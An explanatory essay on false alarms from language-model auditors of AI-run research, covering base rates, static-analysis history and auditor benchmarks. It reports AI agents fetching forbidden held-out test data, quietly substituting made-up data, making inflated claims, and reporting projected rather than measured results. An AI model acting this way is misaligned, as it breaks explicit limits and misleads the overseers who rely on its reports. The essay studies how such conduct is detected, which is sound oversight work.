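# False alarms from automated code and experiment auditors and the burden on human reviewers

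## What is a false alarm, and why can a good auditor be wrong most of the time it raises a flag?

AI systems now plan and run machine-learning experiments with little human help, and each run produces more code and logs than most people have time to read. One answer is to use an auditor, a second program that reads the code, logs or results and reports suspected faults. The auditor is now usually a large language model. Each fault it reports is called a finding, or flag. Somebody then has to triage the finding, which means reading it and deciding whether the fault is real and how much it matters. A finding that reports a fault where there is none is a false alarm, or false positive.

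*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which such an auditor proved useful. The system, also called DiscoveryAgent, was asked to build a model that predicts how a mutation changes a protein's function. The researchers held back the test measurements and told the system not to fetch them. An audit agent with access to the saved code, logs and intermediate reports found that the system had been using cached predictions, traced these to a download of the held-out test data, and identified the round of work in which the download happened. The team went back to a checkpoint from before that round, blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the rest.

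In another session, an auditor of the same kind reported a numerical error in a paper that came out of the system's work. The user pointed to a figure that supported the number, and the auditor then distinguished the quantities involved and dropped the claim. The real leak and this false alarm had both reached the reader as text in a chat window, with nothing in the format to distinguish them.

Queen and colleagues gave the auditor to four researchers, along with a paper that contained 36 deliberate errors. The researchers submitted 33 findings, of which 14 (42%) matched one of the errors. That percentage doesn't show how often the auditor was right, because the other 19 findings may include genuine faults that nobody had planted, and the researchers had already dropped any findings they did not believe. Measuring how often an auditor is right requires some definitions.

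### The terms, on a table of counts

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested a language model on research projects that AI systems had carried out. Given each project's paper, logs and code, the model flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. Suppose it audits 1,000 projects, 100 of which are faulty.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
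|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 78 | 22 | 100 |
| Sound | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 348 | 652 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor flags, here 78 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the auditor flags, here 270 of 900. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 78 of 348, or 22%. The base rate is the share of audited items that contain a fault, here 10%.

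Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row, so they don't change with the mix of faulty and sound projects, as long as the faults are of a similar kind. Precision comes from a column, which combines both rows, so it does depend on the mix. This is why a good auditor can be wrong most of the time it raises a flag.

An auditor's recall and false-positive rate are usually both higher when it is told to report every doubt than when it is told to report only what it is sure of. The pair of values at a given setting is called the operating point. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran one auditor over scientific programs written by an AI model. After a single reading, the auditor flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. Using the same model and instructions, Dong then had it read each program eight times and counted a program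 as flagged if the auditor objected in any reading. The rates rose to 72.8% and 36.0%. Recall alone is therefore weak evidence of an auditor's quality, since an auditor that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

### Four things that people call a false alarm

The definition above sounds firm, but people apply the phrase to at least four different events.

The simplest kind of false alarm is an invented fault. *HalluJudge* (2026), on code review in ordinary software, gives the example of a comment that warns of an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a program's input, on a code change that involves no SQL. In research auditing, one of the models that Dong tested flagged 67 of 140 clean data tables. For at least 48 of those 67, it made a false claim about the row count, the field count, a missing column or a cut-off file. Missing context can cause such errors. *LLM-based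 Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), also on ordinary software, classified 5,896 false positives from security tools and found that truncated context was a major cause, for both language models and older tools. A tool that looks at one function without following the calls into and out of it can easily miss a check elsewhere that makes the code safe.

Other findings are true but do not matter. The main auditor in Dong's study raised only four flags on clean data tables, all of them requests for fuller column descriptions on the same data card. The descriptions may have been thin, but the numbers in the table were fine. Google's engineers use the term "effective false positive" for any warning after which the developer took no positive action, whether or not the warning was correct.

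A misreading of what the author intended is harder to spot, because the auditor's description of the code may be accurate. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether short programs for ordinary coding exercises met their written requirements. The models rejected some correct programs because of requirements that the task never stated or input types that the models had assumed. The same thing happens with scientific code. Dong's auditor at first received a task text that opened with a whole research problem, although the program under audit solved only one step, and the auditor sometimes objected that the step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong rewrote the text around the step, flags on correct programs fell by nearly half.

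The last kind of false alarm is the tester's mistake. The tester treats a piece of work as free of faults when it has one, so a correct flag counts as false. Dong built 74 reports of scientific results that were supposed to be clean, and the auditor flagged 12. Dong then read all 12 flags and found that 8 were correct. Some reports contained a false sentence about where an input came from, and others had a unit label that contradicted the documentation. In the other 4, the auditor had done bad arithmetic or reported a syntax error that was not there. The false-positive rate on those reports is therefore 16% if all the flags are counted as false, and 5% if only the wrong ones are. Most tests of auditors do not include a check of the flags like Dong's.

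These cases call for different remedies. Running the code will expose many invented faults, and a better task description removes some misreadings. Whether to report a true but trivial finding depends on what the reader wants to know. A correct flag on an item wrongly labelled clean should count in the auditor's favour.

### One name, two quantities

The term "false-positive rate" also has two meanings in these papers. Luo and colleagues and Dong use it as defined above, for the share of sound items that the auditor flags. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, use it for the share of flags that are wrong. They ran twelve AI reviewers on scientific papers, including 30 copies to which they had added no errors. A set of models and mechanical checks then classified each flag on those copies as a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. The researchers'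 rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of flags.

If half of the projects are faulty, as in the test sets Luo and colleagues built, the auditor from the table flags 30% of sound projects (150 of 500), and 28% of its flags are wrong (150 of 542). These two figures are so close that a reader could confuse them without noticing. If one project in twenty is faulty, the auditor still flags 30% of sound projects, but 88% of its flags are wrong.

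The gap can also go in the other direction. Zubeldia and colleagues report a rate of 2.8% for their own reviewer, Skepthical, on the clean astrophysics papers, or 3 false flags among 106. There were only 15 papers, so if the three false flags were on different papers, one paper in five had a false alarm. An author who has to answer the reviews would probably care more about the per-paper rate.

Dividing by the number of flags can also make a reviewer look worse when it raises fewer false alarms. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a long structured prompt instead of a one-sentence one, its false flags on the machine-learning papers fell from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from 9% to 13%. On papers with no faults at all, any reviewer that raised a flag would have a rate of 100%, so a low rate depends on the "clean" papers having real faults.

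Some papers reverse the terms. Jin and Chen treat "the code meets the requirement" as the positive verdict, so they call a correct program that the model rejects a "false negative", while other papers call it a false positive. The only reliable way to interpret a reported rate is to check its denominator.

### Why precision collapses when faults are rare

Precision follows from the other three numbers. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. A share *b* of all audited items is faulty, and the auditor flags a share *r* of those, so right flags make up *b* × *r* of everything audited. A share 1 − *b* is sound, and the auditor flags a share *f* of those, which makes (1 − *b*) × *f* wrong flags. Precision is the right flags over all the flags:

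precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given a fault into the probability of a fault given a flag. A second way of writing it is easier to do in the head:

right flags : wrong flags = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

For the auditor in the table, *r* / *f* is 78.3 / 30.0, or about 2.6, so a flag multiplies the odds that a project is faulty by 2.6, whatever the odds were before. Even odds become 2.6 to 1, which is decent, but odds of 1 to 19 become 2.6 to 19.

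The next table shows this calculation for 1,000 projects at four base rates. The last column repeats it for an auditor that raises far fewer flags. Dong measured that auditor on data tables, where it flagged 46.4% of the faulty tables and 2.9% of the clean ones.

| Faulty items per 1,000 | Right flags | False alarms | Precision (recall 78.3%, false-positive rate 30.0%) | Precision (recall 46.4%, false-positive rate 2.9%) |
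|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 392 | 150 | 72% | 94% |
| 100 | 78 | 270 | 22% | 64% |
| 50 | 39 | 285 | 12% | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 297 | 2.6% | 14% |

In every row of the table, the auditor catches 78% of faults and flags three in ten sound projects. But sound projects make up a larger share further down the table, so a larger share of the flags are false. When one project in a hundred is faulty, a reviewer would read about 38 false findings for every real one.

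Better recall barely raises precision. If one project in twenty is faulty, an auditor that improves until it misses nothing raises its precision only from 12% to 15%. For half the flags to be right at that base rate with no loss of recall, the false-positive rate *f* has to fall from 30% to *r* × *b* / (1 − *b*), which is 0.783 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 4%. The required rate is about 9% when one project in ten is faulty and 0.8% when one in a hundred is. The quieter auditor misses more than half of the faulty tables, but its lower false-positive rate gives it nearly four times the precision at a base rate of one in twenty.

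False-alarm rates this low are hard to measure. Dong's 2.9% comes from four flags on 140 clean tables, and the 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%. If recall is 46.4% and one item in twenty is faulty, precision is 78% at the low end of that interval and 30% at the high end. So even 140 clean items, a fair number for this field, are too few to tell whether most of that auditor's flags would be right.

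The argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to programs that watch a network for break-ins, and opens with the example of a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about 100 to 1. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the condition is.

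Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate but 70% recall, the share drops to 58%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the operator gets about a hundred false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what such a system can do more than the detection rate does. Axelsson says the numbers are assumed, but the conclusion holds under most changes to them because it requires only that intrusions be rare.

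Axelsson also considered making the detector stricter, using the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate. At one end of the curve the detector never fires, and at the other it always does. A footnote illustrates the problem with always firing by calling everything with a big red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph. Making a detector stricter moves it along the curve, so it raises fewer false alarms but also detects less. Improving one rate without worsening the other requires a better detector.

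Both the 1999 paper and its revised journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, make a point about silence as well. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always right, simply because there is almost never anything to report. The same goes for research audits. With one project in twenty faulty, about 98% of the projects that the auditor from the table leaves unflagged are sound. That is less impressive than it looks, given that 95% were sound before anyone audited anything. (The journal version also shows how slippery the vocabulary is. It defines the false alarm rate as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, and shortly afterwards writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms.)

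### A base rate of what?

Faults in AI-run research are far more common than break-ins were at Axelsson's installation, but the rate depends on what counts as a fault and what counts as one item.

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) built an auditor that reads the full record of an AI research run and looks for 14 kinds of integrity violation, from invented citations to tuning on test data. It reported at least one violation in 299 of 300 runs, and 13.2 per run on average. These figures are high partly because the researchers deliberately left the hidden test files within reach and the time limits unenforced, to see what the agents would do, and partly because more than half of the findings concern how the agents wrote up their work, such as inflated claims about its contribution. Still, the base rate for a run containing any violation is close to 100%, so a program that flagged every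 run without reading it would be right nearly every time but useless.

The useful question is whether each finding is right. On 60 other runs that human experts had labelled, 87.1% of the auditor's findings were correct, at a recall of 83.3%. If that precision carries over to the 300 runs, a reviewer would see between one and two false alarms per run, among eleven or twelve real violations. These results include no false-positive rate in the sense of the earlier table, and it is not obvious how to define one, because nobody can count the places in a run of several hundred steps where the auditor might have raised a flag and rightly did not. Axelsson faced a similar problem and had to decide whether to count log records or groups of ten.

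Narrower faults are rarer. Luo and colleagues ran two AI research systems 20 times each in a test for leaks and saw no system peek at the test data in any of the 40 runs. To test their auditor on data leakage, they had to insert leaks into existing projects by hand until half of them leaked. But one of the two systems quietly used a subset of the data or made-up data in 2 of its 20 runs, and the other did something similar in 5 of 20. Base rates of one in ten or one in four are therefore realistic for that fault, at least with 2025 systems. For leakage, the right base rate could be the one in the bottom row of the table, or lower. An auditor that checks for both faults will have a different precision on each, even if its recall and false-positive rate are the same.

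### Many small checks

Most audits check many things about the same piece of work, such as whether the test data leaked, whether the baseline is fair, and whether the numbers in the table match the log. Even if each check is quite reliable, the audit as a whole can still raise false alarms often. If an audit runs twenty independent checks, and each wrongly flags a sound item 2% of the time, the chance that a sound item passes all twenty is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. The audit therefore flags about a third of all sound items, which is about as bad as the auditor in the first table. With fifty such checks, it flags 64%.

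That auditor's 30.0% false alarm rate is an average over four detectors, one for each kind of fault, whose separate rates ran from 22% to 42%. Luo and colleagues tested each detector on its own set of projects. If all four were run on one sound project and erred independently, at least one would raise a false alarm 77% of the time.

The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that the checks raise false alarms independently. If all twenty checks flag the same odd-looking but harmless items, the total stays near 2%; if they never flag the same item, it reaches 40%. Repeated readings by one model overlap a great deal. Dong's auditor flagged 19.8% of the correct scientific programs on one reading. Eight independent readings at that rate would have flagged 83% of them at least once, but the measured figure was 36.0%. Checks that look for different problems should overlap less than eight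 readings that look for the same one, though that is a guess and depends on the checks.

A cautious designer can calculate how often each check may raise a false alarm by assuming that the checks err independently. If one project in twenty is faulty, half the flags are right when the whole audit has a false-positive rate of about 4%. With twenty checks, each can have a false-positive rate of roughly 0.2%, or one false alarm in every 500 sound projects.

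## What did static-analysis tools teach about warnings that developers ignore?

Static-analysis tools are programs that check other programs' code without running it. Most apply a set of fixed rules, for example that code which acquires a lock must also release it, and print a warning wherever the code seems to break one. Software companies have shown programmers these warnings since the early 2000s, and many of the warnings have been wrong or unimportant, so there is a long record of how people react to them. That record covers only ordinary software, and research auditing is too new to have a comparable one.

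Academic papers on the tools are of limited help here. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analyzers for security, lists 182 papers whose only detection statistic was the number of vulnerabilities found. Only 43 papers reported precision and only 9 reported a false-positive rate, perhaps because few test sets list all their faults. The more useful evidence comes from companies that deployed the tools and described what their engineers did.

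### Three failed attempts at Google

FindBugs, created by William Pugh and David Hovemeyer, searches compiled Java programs for patterns that tend to cause bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) recounts how a small Google team tried three times to make FindBugs part of engineers' daily work.

In 2006 Google began running FindBugs every night over all of its code and putting the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers looked at the dashboard. It was outside their usual routine, and anyone who did visit had to separate the new warnings from the old ones.

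The team then sorted the warnings itself, reading each night's new ones and filing bug reports for the most important. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers joined in for a company-wide "Fixit" week. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 warnings, filed bug reports for 1,746 (44% of those reviewed) and fixed 640 (16%). So at least 1,100 of the reported warnings stayed unfixed. Sadowski and colleagues concluded that many of the warnings pointed to real bugs, but that a significant fraction were not important enough to fix, and that sorting warnings by hand could not keep up at Google's scale.

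In the last attempt, FindBugs ran whenever an engineer sent a change for review and posted its warnings as comments in the review thread. Engineers could suppress false positives and filter the comments by the tool's confidence. This put the warnings where people were already looking, but Google dropped the feature in 2011, when it replaced its review tool. Engineers had lost confidence in the results, and because each could filter differently, two people looking at the same change might see different warnings. *Tricorder*, an earlier paper by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), adds that results sometimes arrived late or out of date. By 2014, only 35 developers at Google used the command-line version of FindBugs, and 20 of them used it once.

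False alarms in the strict sense explain only part of why developers ignored warnings. The dashboard failed before most engineers had judged its accuracy, and the problem during the Fixit week was mostly warnings that were true.

### Counting what the developer did

Google's engineers concluded that they should count effective false positives, the warnings that led to no positive action, rather than the tool's mistakes. In a later book chapter on static analysis, Google gives the example of a check on Java hash tables. It flags calls to a method named "contains", which looks for a value, because programmers often use it when they mean to look for a key. If a programmer did mean the value, the warning is mistaken, but it is not an effective false positive if the programmer switches to the equivalent method "containsValue" because the name is clearer. A correct warning is an effective false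 positive if the developer ignores it because they don't understand it.

Counting every ignored warning as a false alarm measures how much a tool annoys developers better than it measures whether the warnings are correct. A serious fault that developers ignore counts against the tool as much as an invented one, and some developers dismiss even serious faults. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug-finder, describe showing customers a clear memory error in important code and asking what would happen if the program hit it. The customers replied that it would crash and somebody would call.

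Google's limit on effective false positives depends on where the warning appears. A check in the compiler stops the build, so the limit is zero. It must also concern correctness rather than style, and should come with a mechanical fix where possible. Before enabling a check, the responsible team runs it over the whole codebase and fixes every existing violation, so only developers who introduce a new violation see the error. Google does not show compiler warnings that let the build continue, at least for Java and C++, because developers kept ignoring them.

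Checks that comment during code review are allowed more false alarms, up to 10%, because developers expect imperfect feedback at that point. In a footnote, Sadowski and colleagues say their first author initially chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily", but that it seems to suit developers and matches the cutoff for similar systems at other companies. They report no experiment comparing how developers respond to different rates, such as 5% and 20%. The 10% limit has worked for Google, but another limit might work as well.

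### How Tricorder retires a bad check

The platform that enforces the review-time limit is Tricorder, which Google has used since July 2013. It runs many separate checks on each change and posts the results in the review tool with a few buttons. A reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a repair. Either of them can click "Not useful", which leads to a bug report addressed to the people who wrote the check, and the author can apply a suggested fix directly. In the 2015 paper, Sadowski and colleagues define a score for each check:

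not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

Google's Tricorder team tracked the share of developers' feedback clicks that marked a check's warnings "not useful". If the share reached 10%, the team put the check on probation and its authors had to show progress. Above 25%, the team could switch the check off immediately, though it usually worked with the authors instead. By 2018, the team disabled any check above 10% until its authors improved it.

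Rewording a warning was often enough to fix it. One check flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody reported the check as wrong because the number of placeholders in their code matched the number of arguments. The check was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and these users had written others. The team changed the message to state this, and the complaints stopped. For another analyzer, 75% of the bug reports came from people misreading its messages.

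The loop also depends on everyone seeing the same results. Google's review tool once let each user hide the output of particular checks. When the engineers removed that option, users complained immediately, and following up on the complaints exposed real defects in the checks. The C++ style checker had been running on Objective-C files and producing nonsense, and the HTML style checker was so rarely helpful that the team shut it down. Developers had been hiding the output of both for some time without telling anyone.

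By definition, a warning that a developer silently skips is an effective false positive, but it produces no click and so does not enter the formula. In the 2015 data, Tricorder produced about 93,000 findings on an average day, compared with 716 clicks on "Please fix" and 48 on "Not useful". Most of the other findings never appeared in a review because they concerned lines that the author had not changed, and Google could not measure how many people viewed the rest. The formula also misses useful warnings, because many developers fix a fault before the reviewer sees it, which leaves no click either.

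Google later put the overall effective false-positive rate at just below 5%. That rate was probably calculated from clicks, because the 2018 figures of 250 "Not useful" clicks a day and somewhat more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks give about the same ratio. If so, it is best read as a measure of how often warnings irritate people enough that they click "Not useful".

### How many wrong warnings people put up with

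Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010), who sold the static-analysis tool Coverity, write in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that more than 30% false positives "easily cause problems". People start ignoring the tool and miss the true bugs among the false ones. As their trust falls, they dismiss complicated real bugs as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aimed for below 20% false positives on its established checks, and when it had to choose, it typically preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

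The 30% figure comes from experience with about 700 customers, and Bessey and colleagues give no data to support it. They also call a single rate simplistic. The earliest reports matter most, because people dismiss the tool if the first three or so are wrong. A false alarm that looks stupid does extra damage, because whoever pushed for buying the tool usually has at least one enemy in the company who could use it against them.

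Coverity's developers also observed that programmers often call a warning false when they don't understand it. One customer insisted that the C standard permits writing one element past the end of an array, which it does not, and the two sides had to agree to disagree. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, because these errors were hard to explain to many users, though not too difficult to find. The company could make its analysis for removing false alarms as elaborate as it liked, because users never saw that analysis and didn't need it explained. Some teams now use language models to filter out false alarms.

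Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey and received 375 replies. When asked what share of a tool's warnings could be false before the tool became unacceptable, 90% of respondents would accept up to 5%, 47% up to 15%, and only 24% up to 20%. Christakis and Bird advise designers to aim for no more than 15–20%, but a tool at the upper end of that range would be too noisy for about three quarters of respondents.

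Survey answers may differ from what people do. Only 9% of respondents had used static-analysis tools and then stopped. The main reasons they gave were a change in team policy, a move to another team or company, and the lack of a tool that fitted their needs. Too many false positives ranked third among complaints about the tools, behind having the wrong checks on by default and badly written messages. To learn how people behave at different false-alarm rates, researchers have to set the rate and observe the results, as laboratory studies of alarms do.

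Interviews with developers produced findings similar to the ranking of complaints. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, 16 professionals at one large company and 4 graduate students with industry experience. Fourteen complained about the tools' output, a category that included false positives, the volume of results and poor layout. Nineteen said the results did not explain well enough what the problem was, why it was a problem or what to do instead. Some thought they could live with false positives and long lists if the results were presented better. The sample is small and includes only people who had used the tools, so it cannot show why others never started.

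These percentages are all shares of warnings, so the comparable figure for Luo and colleagues' auditor is the 88% of its flags that were wrong when one project in twenty was faulty. That is almost three times the level at which Coverity's customers began ignoring its warnings.

### The same analysis at a different moment

A low false positive rate is not enough to make developers act on warnings. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes an example involving Infer, a tool that looks for errors such as the use of a missing value, often by following the code through several functions. Facebook's engineers first ran Infer every night on the whole Android app, went through the resulting list, and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The engineers had worked to get the false positive rate below what they believed was 20%, but the developers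 fixed almost none of the issues.

When Infer began commenting on each code change as it came up for review, the fix rate rose to over 70%. O'Hearn, who worked on the tool, dates the lesson to 2014 in the slides for *Keynote Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale* and stresses that the analysis itself had not changed.

Facebook's developers offered two explanations. First, a developer who receives a report about an unrelated problem has to set aside their current work and recall the other problem, whereas an author whose change is under review already has the code in mind. Second, comments on a change are more relevant because they usually reach the person who caused the fault. A nightly list may assign the fault to someone who has never touched that code, and the person who wrote the code may have left the company.

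However, this was not a controlled comparison, because the nightly list covered the whole app, while the review comments covered only faults that the change introduced. Old bugs are probably less serious on average, because testing and review have already caught many of the serious ones. Sadowski and colleagues found signs of this at Google, where developers called 74% of the issues flagged during compilation "real problems", but only 21% of those in code that was already checked in. Some of the jump from near zero to 70% may therefore come from showing developers more serious bugs, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

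### Teams that accept the noise

Some developers tolerate tools that produce many false positives. In the blog post *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017), a programmer who had worked on such tools as a graduate student, recalled learning that nobody would use one with many false positives. By 2017, however, O'Callahan was seeing people on various projects "ploughing through reams of false positives" in case some were real. The post quotes a user of one very expensive tool that missed obvious bugs and flagged sound code seemingly at random, who still thought it worthwhile if it caught bugs that people had missed. The post gives no numbers, and its only commenter, who believed he recognised the tool, called it the bane of his existence.

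Among Christakis and Bird's respondents, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives even if the tool then missed some real issues, while 50.7% thought finding more real issues was worth the extra false positives.

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company tolerating different rates of false alarms for different readers. Its security tool, Zoncolan, tracks untrusted data, such as what a user types into a form, as it flows towards sensitive operations. The company accepts more false alarms from this tool because a missed fault could expose people's private data. Zoncolan comments directly on a developer's change only for categories of fault with very few false alarms. Less certain findings go to a security engineer on call, who decides whether to block the change. The rest go onto a list that security engineers search and filter on a dashboard. Over six months the tool caught 211 severe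 faults at review time and 122 more through the full list.

So a dashboard, the format that failed at Google, can work when reading it is somebody's job. Google found something similar on a smaller scale. It shows the results of some noisier checks in its code-browsing tool, where dedicated clean-up teams review them. But even specialists tolerate only so many false alarms. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, so most of the reports its readers saw were not false.

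Developers can also become more tolerant of noisy warnings. Google offers some checks only to projects that ask for them, and a check that suggested more readable Java code began that way because users feared it would be noisy. They later asked for more of its results. Google credits this change to the trust it had built over years of showing them only warnings it was confident about.

### What carries over to auditors that write free text

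Each warning from FindBugs or Tricorder comes from a named check that people can measure, reword or switch off. An auditor built on a language model usually reads the work and writes its own description of what it finds. What the older tools showed about how people respond to warnings should still apply to such an auditor, but much of what they showed about managing the tool may not. Both judgments are inferences from ordinary software.

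Readers will probably still treat findings they don't understand as false alarms, and give up on an auditor whose first few findings are wrong. A language model can make a finding easier to understand by explaining the particular case, while a fixed rule prints the same sentence every time, but the model explains invented faults just as fluently as real ones.

The lesson about timing applies less well to experiments written by AI systems. Reports at review time succeeded at Facebook partly because the author still had the code in mind. When an AI system has written the experiment, no person may ever have had it in mind, and the reviewer has to work it out from scratch no matter when the finding arrives. Early reports have other benefits in research, such as stopping a faulty run before it uses up its computing budget, but timing alone is unlikely to produce a 70% fix rate.

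Tricorder's scoring needs findings that fall into stable groups. The nearest equivalent is to make the auditor label each finding with a category from a fixed list, as Siow and colleagues did with 14 kinds of integrity violation. A team can then score each category from people's verdicts and hide those that score badly with ordinary code. Google could repair or remove one noisy sub-check and keep the related ones, but a team that hides "data leakage" because half of those findings are wrong also loses the half that are right. Rewording the auditor's instructions is meant to be more precise, but its effects are less predictable because the same text governs every category.

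Small samples are another obstacle for research groups, since they lack the thousands of clicks Google collects each day. If a group has judged 20 findings in a category and 2 were wrong, the observed false-alarm rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. That range is too wide to tell whether the category deserves promotion or has passed the level at which Google considered switching a check off immediately.

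Consistency from run to run may be the hardest feature of static-analysis tools for a language-model auditor to reproduce. Coverity stored each user's verdict on a warning and reapplied it when the warning reappeared, even after the code was edited. Infer recognises a repeated issue from its type and the parts of its message that do not depend on location. Bessey and colleagues banned random choices in the analysis and tried to keep results from changing by more than 5% between releases. Developers in Christakis and Bird's survey also asked for deterministic tools, since otherwise they could not tell whether they had fixed an issue. A language model may describe the same fault differently each time or fail to report it, and Dong's auditor raised some false alarms on one reading but not on another. A reviewer who dismisses a false alarm may therefore see a new one in the next audit, and a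 real finding that disappears after a repair may have disappeared by chance.

The limit of zero false alarms for checks that stop the build depends most heavily on the checks being fixed rules. Google's engineers could run a candidate check over billions of lines of code and look at what it flagged before letting it block anyone. Even the auditor with the lowest false-alarm rate described so far flagged 2.9% of clean tables. In an audit of research, only deterministic checks should therefore be able to halt a run automatically. One such check could read the access log to see whether the run opened the held-out test file.

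## How often are language-model auditors wrong about research code and experiment logs?

Since 2025, several groups have tested language-model auditors on research, with widely different results. Two auditors each flagged about 0.5% of the sound items in one test, while an auditor flagged 97% of the sound items in another test. The tests differed in the models used, the question each auditor had to answer, the material it could read, and how the researchers decided which flags were false.

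### The same projects with and without their logs

Luo and colleagues tested their auditor on projects from two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a machine-learning study from the idea to the written paper. The auditor flagged 78.3% of faulty projects and 30.0% of sound ones. They also ran it without the logs and code.

The researchers looked for four faults: inappropriate benchmark selection (testing a method on easy or flattering datasets), data leakage (letting test data into training), metric misuse (reporting whichever measure makes the result look good), and post-hoc selection bias (trying many methods on the test data and reporting only the winners). For each fault, they built a set of 200 projects, half of them with the fault, and labelled the projects by hand. Leakage and metric misuse were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers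 planted both. To plant a leak, for example, they rewrote the code so that the training set included the test set, and edited the logs to match.

The auditor was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It received rules for spotting one fault at a time and answered yes or no for each project. A false positive in this study is a yes on a project without that fault.

| Fault | Recall, paper only | False-positive rate, paper only | Recall, with logs and code | False-positive rate, with logs and code |
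|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it performed close to chance. On leakage it did worse than chance, flagging 56 of the 100 sound projects and 47 of the 100 leaky ones. This is not surprising, since a leak in the code and logs leaves little trace in the paper.

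Access to the logs and code cut the false-positive rate for leakage by more than half. For post-hoc selection bias, it doubled recall but barely changed the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate for benchmark selection fell by only ten points and was then the highest of the four, probably because logs can't show whether a dataset was too easy. Each rate is based on 100 sound projects, so the 22% for leakage has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 31%. The difference between leakage and metric misuse could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between leakage and benchmark selection is probably real.

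Luo and colleagues scored only the auditors' yes-or-no answers, not their explanations. An auditor could therefore get credit for flagging a leaky project while pointing to the wrong line, as Dong's auditor did for 2 of the 23 fabricated results it caught. A person triaging the findings would see more bad explanations than the rates in the table suggest.

### Did this number come from a real run?

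The auditor in *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had a much narrower task, which was to decide whether to reject individual numbers submitted by coding agents. The agents reran experiments from published machine-learning papers and submitted one number for each result they were trying to reproduce. They could see the published scores, so an agent could match a score without doing the work. The auditor therefore read the scripts, logs and output files behind each number.

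The auditor could reject a number only if the agent had copied it without measuring anything, replaced the measuring procedure, altered an input to the formula, chosen what to report after seeing the results, or computed the wrong statistic. One instance of the model, the Finder, proposed violations and cited the place in the files that showed them. Another, the Refuter, tried to overturn each proposal. A rejection also required that the evidence be specific, that the violation have a real effect on the number, and that the Refuter fail to overturn it. If the evidence fell short, the auditor marked the number "uncertain" and let it stand. A crashed run or a score that missed the published one was not in itself grounds for rejection.

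Two people then checked all 818 numbers from eight randomly chosen papers, including those that neither auditor had rejected. Each wrote down a judgment before seeing the other's, and they agreed that 39 numbers were invalid and 779 valid. A false positive here is a valid number that the auditor rejected.

| Auditor | Rejected | Rightly | Wrongly | Invalid numbers missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
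| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 31 | 4 | 8 | 88.6% | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 28 | 24 | 4 | 15 | 85.7% | 61.5% |

Both false-positive rates are 0.5%. The faults arose naturally and affected about one number in twenty. At that base rate, 88% of the flags from Luo and colleagues' auditor would be wrong, compared with about one in eight here.

One of the rejected results could be detected only from the execution record. The task was to time one pass through a dataset. The run took about 32.5 seconds, but the agent instead reported 206 seconds, a figure it had projected from timings on part of the data. The files were also edited minutes after the process had ended. The reported time passed the numerical test, and the true time would have passed too.

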